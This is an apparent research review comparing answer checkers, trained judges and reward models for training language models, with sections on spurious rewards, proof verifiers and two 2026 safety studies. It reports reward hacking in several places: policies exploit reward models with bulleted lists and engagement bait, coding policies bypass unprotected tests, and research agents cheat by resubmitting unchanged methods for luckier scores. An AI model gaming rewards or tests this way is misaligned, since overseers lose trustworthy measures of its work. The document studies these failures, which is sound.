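Somebody has already worked out the answer to a mathematics problem that has an answer key, so the scorer has information that a judge of open-ended answers lacks. But answer checkers make mistakes too, and some models improve even when the reward is random.

### Accuracy, cost and range

Programs that check answers against a key rarely make mistakes when the answers are whole numbers. They make more when the answer is an equation, a matrix or a set, because one correct answer can be written in many forms. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify, a widely used checking program, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about whether an answer matched the key. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94% of them. Because the sample includes only disagreements,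 this figure doesn't show how often Math-Verify fails overall.

Without a key, judges make many more mistakes. *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues), an earlier paper from the same group at Meta, tested judges on solutions to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. A judge with 32 billion parameters gave the right verdict 70% of the time. Training it to judge raised this to 81%, and a trained judge that also had reference answers reached 92%. A verdict counted as right if it matched that of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that marked the solutions, so these figures measure agreement between models.

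Judging also takes a lot of computation. A program can compare a final answer with the key in a fraction of a second, and most of the effort goes into obtaining the key. In the Meta experiments, a run could have 1,000 updates, each with 32 questions and eight answers per question, which makes 256,000 answers to score. If the judge instead compares every pair of answers in both orders, each question needs 56 comparisons, or about 1.8 million per run. Choosing one answer at random and comparing the other seven with it, again in both orders, cuts the 56 to 14. Training the judge took 128 high-end GPUs, twice as many as training the much smaller policy.

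In return, a judge can score almost any task, while a checker works only on questions with a definite answer. Developers who want many such questions tend to collect short numerical or multiple-choice ones, which can distort what the policy learns.

A frozen judge also becomes less reliable during training, because the policy moves towards the wrong answers that the judge accepts. An exact-match checker accepts very few wrong answers, and in Zhou's experiment the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed when the answer key supplied the reward. Whitehouse and colleagues trained three copies of the same judge, one on the policy's own answers, one on answers from a weaker Llama model and one on answers from a stronger Qwen model. All three became more accurate on the kind of answers they were trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's answers helped the policy improve further.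 A judge may therefore need retraining as the policy's answers change.

### A trained judge against a checker and a reward model

The Meta group's method, RLLM, has two stages. In the first, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and GPT-OSS-120B marks each one right or wrong. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then trains as a judge on about 18,800 of these solutions, using GRPO. For each solution, it writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and it receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the mark and 0 if it doesn't. In the second stage, the judge scores the policy's new answers, and these scores are the rewards for training the policy with GRPO.

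In separate runs, the researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 problems whose answers Math-Verify can check and on 3,000 whose answers it can't. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, all with numerical answers. Before training, the policy scored 35.2%.

| Source of the score | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---:|---:|
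| Math-Verify, with answer key | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| RLLM judge, with answer key | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| Scalar reward model, no key | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| RLLM judge, no key | 41.2 | 43.4 |

The largest gap between the judge and the checker, 43.2 to 35.7, is an unfair comparison because it comes from the hard-to-check problems, which the researchers chose because Math-Verify can't validate their answers. On problems it can check, the judge's lead is 1.3 points, which is too small to mean much on tests of this size. A more interesting result is that a policy that never had an answer key scored 43.4, while one trained with a key on problems suited to the checker scored 39.6. Harder problems may account for part of this difference, since the judge's own results were about 2 points better with them. The judge also reads the whole solution, so it can mark down faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right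 number.

The judge was far stronger than the policy, though, and had learned from a model that was stronger still. A developer who is training the best model available has no such judge. When the judge was instead a copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, not trained to judge, the policy's accuracy reached 38.8%, so a small model can apparently learn something from its own verdicts. Training that copy to judge raised its accuracy as a judge only from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy then reached 37.8%. The same kind of training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 11 points.

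Scalar reward models did poorly. Skywork-Reward-V2, the best public model on a leading test of reward models, raised accuracy on the hard-to-check problems by less than one percentage point. Another scalar model, Athene, lowered it to 29.8%. High accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a policy well.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained the policy on 1,000 real chatbot requests, whose answers no program can check. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% after training with Skywork. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts it rose from 6.4% to 8.5%, compared with 6.0% after training with Skywork. On creative writing, RLLM reached 14.7% and Athene 15.8%. But these runs skipped the first stage and used a copy of the policy, with no training as a judge, to compare answers in pairs. The researchers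 leave training a judge for chat to future work. The evidence for the two-stage method therefore comes only from problems that have correct answers, even if the policy never sees them.

### Whether mathematics training improves open-ended answers

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that several models trained on mathematics did badly at chat and creative writing. Such training teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, which might also help it plan an essay or give advice, but these models averaged between 8.2 and 37.4 over three chat benchmarks and one writing benchmark. Models of similar size trained on a reward model's scores averaged between 42.4 and 54.1.

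Those averages overstate the case against RLVR. At least two of the mathematics models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, not by trial and reward. The cleanest comparison uses models that all started from Qwen2.5-7B before any post-training:

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 | −5.1 |
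| Mathematics, answer key | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 | 25.5 |
| Chat, reward model, no reasoning | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 30.3 |
| Chat, reward model, with reasoning | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen's own full post-training | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone produced about three-quarters of the gain that training on chat did. Much of this gain probably comes from learning to answer a question and then stop, which a model fresh from pretraining often fails to do. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, so such failures lower the score a lot. The two runs also came from different teams, which used different data and settings. Still, the results suggest that mathematics training greatly improves a pretrained model's open-ended answers, though it falls well short of training on chat.

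The study's main experiment keeps the reasoning step from RLVR but uses no answer key. The policy reasons before it replies, and a reward model scores only the reply. For each run, Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a matching policy that replied without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on the three chat benchmarks with reasoning and 35.8 without. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.2 and 31.8. Language models judge these benchmarks, but human evaluators also preferred the reasoning version of a Llama model on WildBench.

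The choice of reward model mattered more than reasoning did. A Llama policy that averaged 11.5 on chat reached 39.0 when trained with a newer Skywork reward model, but only 14.8 with the weaker ArmoRM. With the newer Skywork model, however, accuracy on a cleaned-up version of the MMLU knowledge test fell from 61.1% to 47.7%, a loss that didn't occur with the older Skywork model. Policies that replied immediately exploited the reward by overusing surface features such as bulleted lists, while those that reasoned first used subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

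Developers don't have to choose one kind of training. When Bhaskar and colleagues mixed chat and mathematics questions in equal numbers, both skills improved.

### Gamed checks and meaningless rewards

An accurate check can still reward the wrong skill. With a multiple-choice question, the policy can work backwards from the options instead of solving the problem. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of university-level questions, o3's accuracy fell from 69% to 63% and that of Qwen3-235B from 69% to 56%. Some drop is expected because open questions are harder, so the effect on training is stronger evidence. A small Qwen model trained only on multiple-choice questions reached 17.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.7% after training on problems that require a full mathematical expression. The researchers suspect that the reward had reinforced the shortcut, even though the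 options it rewarded were correct.

Tests for code also have loopholes. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, every unprotected run on hard coding problems ended with the policy bypassing the tests. This is usually easier to confirm than flattery or padding, because a person can read the program and see that it doesn't do the task.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) raises a different doubt, about how much the reward contributes. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 percentage points when the key held correct answers, 24.1 points when it held deliberately wrong ones, and 21.4 points when rewards were random. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the wrong-answer or random rewards.

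The researchers think training brought out a habit the Qwen model already had. Before training, it reasoned by writing code, without running it, in 65% of its answers, and this rose to over 90% under every reward. Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the increase under them had to come from the update itself. The researchers trace it to GRPO's clipping step, which tends to favour behaviour that is already common. When they removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

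*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that training brings out answers the model memorized in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in more than half of cases, so the problems were probably in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, since training could bring out both a useful habit and remembered answers.

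This affects how to interpret experiments with judges and self-rewarding, because many of them train Qwen models on mathematics. A gain in such a run shows that the judge supplied useful information only if random rewards fail to produce the same gain. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran that control, and random rewards added almost nothing. In a rough equivalent from the Meta experiments, Math-Verify supplied the reward on problems it couldn't check, and the policy improved by only half a point, so a poor reward was not enough to produce a large gain there. Bhaskar and colleagues ran their detailed comparisons of reward models and training questions on Llama, partly to avoid Qwen's peculiarities.

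### Proofs and optimisation problems

Some tasks fall between problems whose answers can be matched to a key and open-ended requests such as advice. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but no simple program can check one written in ordinary language. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, but it could give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward.

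The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to grade its own proof, and it received a higher reward for accurately assessing a flawed proof than for claiming that the proof was sound. As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to assess, so DeepSeek had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the second model check the faults it reported. A proof got a low score if enough of the confirmed reports agreed on that score, and full marks if no reported fault was confirmed. DeepSeek trained the next verifier on these automatic labels, which replaced the human experts in the last rounds.

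The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a large amount of computation for each problem. This is the best evidence that a learned scorer can keep up with an improving policy. But a second reader can confirm a fault in a proof, whereas using a second model to check whether advice is tactless only produces another judgment.

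Optimisation problems are another middle case. Nobody may know the shortest route through 1,000 cities, but a program can check that a route visits every city and measure its length. *Reinforcement Learning Without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses such problems for training, with a method called RiVER. The model being trained writes 16 programs for each problem, and the evaluator runs them all on the same ten hidden test cases.

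Using the raw scores as rewards causes two problems. A test case with scores in the thousands outweighs one with scores in the tens. And a mediocre solution that the policy writes often can outweigh an excellent one that it writes once. If the best program has an advantage of 2 and six similar mediocre ones have 0.5 each, the mediocre approach gets a total push of 3. RiVER therefore ranks the programs separately on each test case and converts rank $r$ in a group of $G$ programs into a reward:

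$$s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the program ranks first}\\[2pt] \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{G-1-r}{G-3},\,0,\,1\right)-0.5 & \text{if it is valid but not first}\\[2pt] -1 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

With 16 programs and no ties, the first-ranked program scores 1, the second 0.5, the eighth about 0.04 and the last −0.5. Each program's average score over the ten test cases is its advantage in GRPO.

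Lin and colleagues trained two models on just 12 problems from AtCoder, a site for programming contests. Qwen3-8B's rating on a benchmark of similar contests rose from 845 to 987, and GLM-Z1-9B's from 805 to 962, though both models still ranked below more than three-quarters of human participants. The training also raised average accuracy on three tests of ordinary coding problems with right and wrong answers, by 2.4 points for Qwen and 3.5 for GLM. Training on raw scores instead of rankings left Qwen's accuracy almost unchanged but raised GLM's by about 2 points, so the case for ranking is clearer for Qwen.

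Graded scores have an advantage over right-or-wrong ones on hard problems. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 of its attempts fail, and the group then gives GRPO no training signal. Measured scores nearly always differ between at least some of the attempts. Judges of open-ended answers can also give graded scores, but RiVER's evaluator directly measures what the task asks for, which no program can do for the quality of advice.

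### What developers do

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to train R1 on reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken extra computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes using rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, V3.2 was trained with a generative reward model that uses a separate rubric for each prompt.

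Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had its Kimi K2 model (2025) judge its own open-ended answers. The model compares pairs of answers using both general rubrics and rubrics written for particular prompts. To keep the judge from drifting, Moonshot continually updates it with the policy's answers to questions that can be checked. Moonshot hopes that a judge that stays accurate on those questions will also judge essays better, and that it will improve along with the policy. This is plausible for errors of fact or logic, but accuracy on checkable questions is little evidence of good judgement about tone or tact. Moonshot also wrote rules against known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. It acknowledged that these rules can favour answers that sound confident, even when doubt is appropriate.

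Qwen-AgentWorld (2026) likewise combined a judge with rule-based checks. Developers commonly use a program to check the work where possible, and limit or anchor the learned scorer elsewhere.

### Two results from safety research

Two studies from August 2026 show how much a measurable target can matter within one field. The first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each behaviour was measured by three to five benchmarks. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and running training methods and reading one another's results. The agents' own weights didn't change, but the benchmark scores guided their search much as a reward guides training.

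The best methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. Hidden data and monitoring of the agents' code limited the effect of the cheating, as did using several benchmarks at once, since improvement on a single benchmark did not generalise.

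The second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), has no benchmark and instead tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for safety research experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

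People find the task hard too. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement reaches 77% in the benchmark because it keeps only choices that researchers felt strongly about after discussion, with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

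Apart from the presence of a benchmark, the two studies differ in that the agents could try an idea, see it fail and try another, while the models in *TASTE* had to choose without running anything. But a judge that supplies rewards for research proposals is in the same position as the *TASTE* models. If mistakes were random, a judge that is right 60% of the time would need about ten times as many comparisons as one that is right 77% of the time to give an equally clear signal. More comparisons won't remove mistakes that follow a pattern, and the policy will learn that pattern.

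*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests one possible pattern of this kind. It compares more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with the work of human researchers in four areas of computer science. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to recent human papers on presentation and furthest behind them on expected success. A judge that gives too much weight to presentation would therefore reward the policy for what it already does well.
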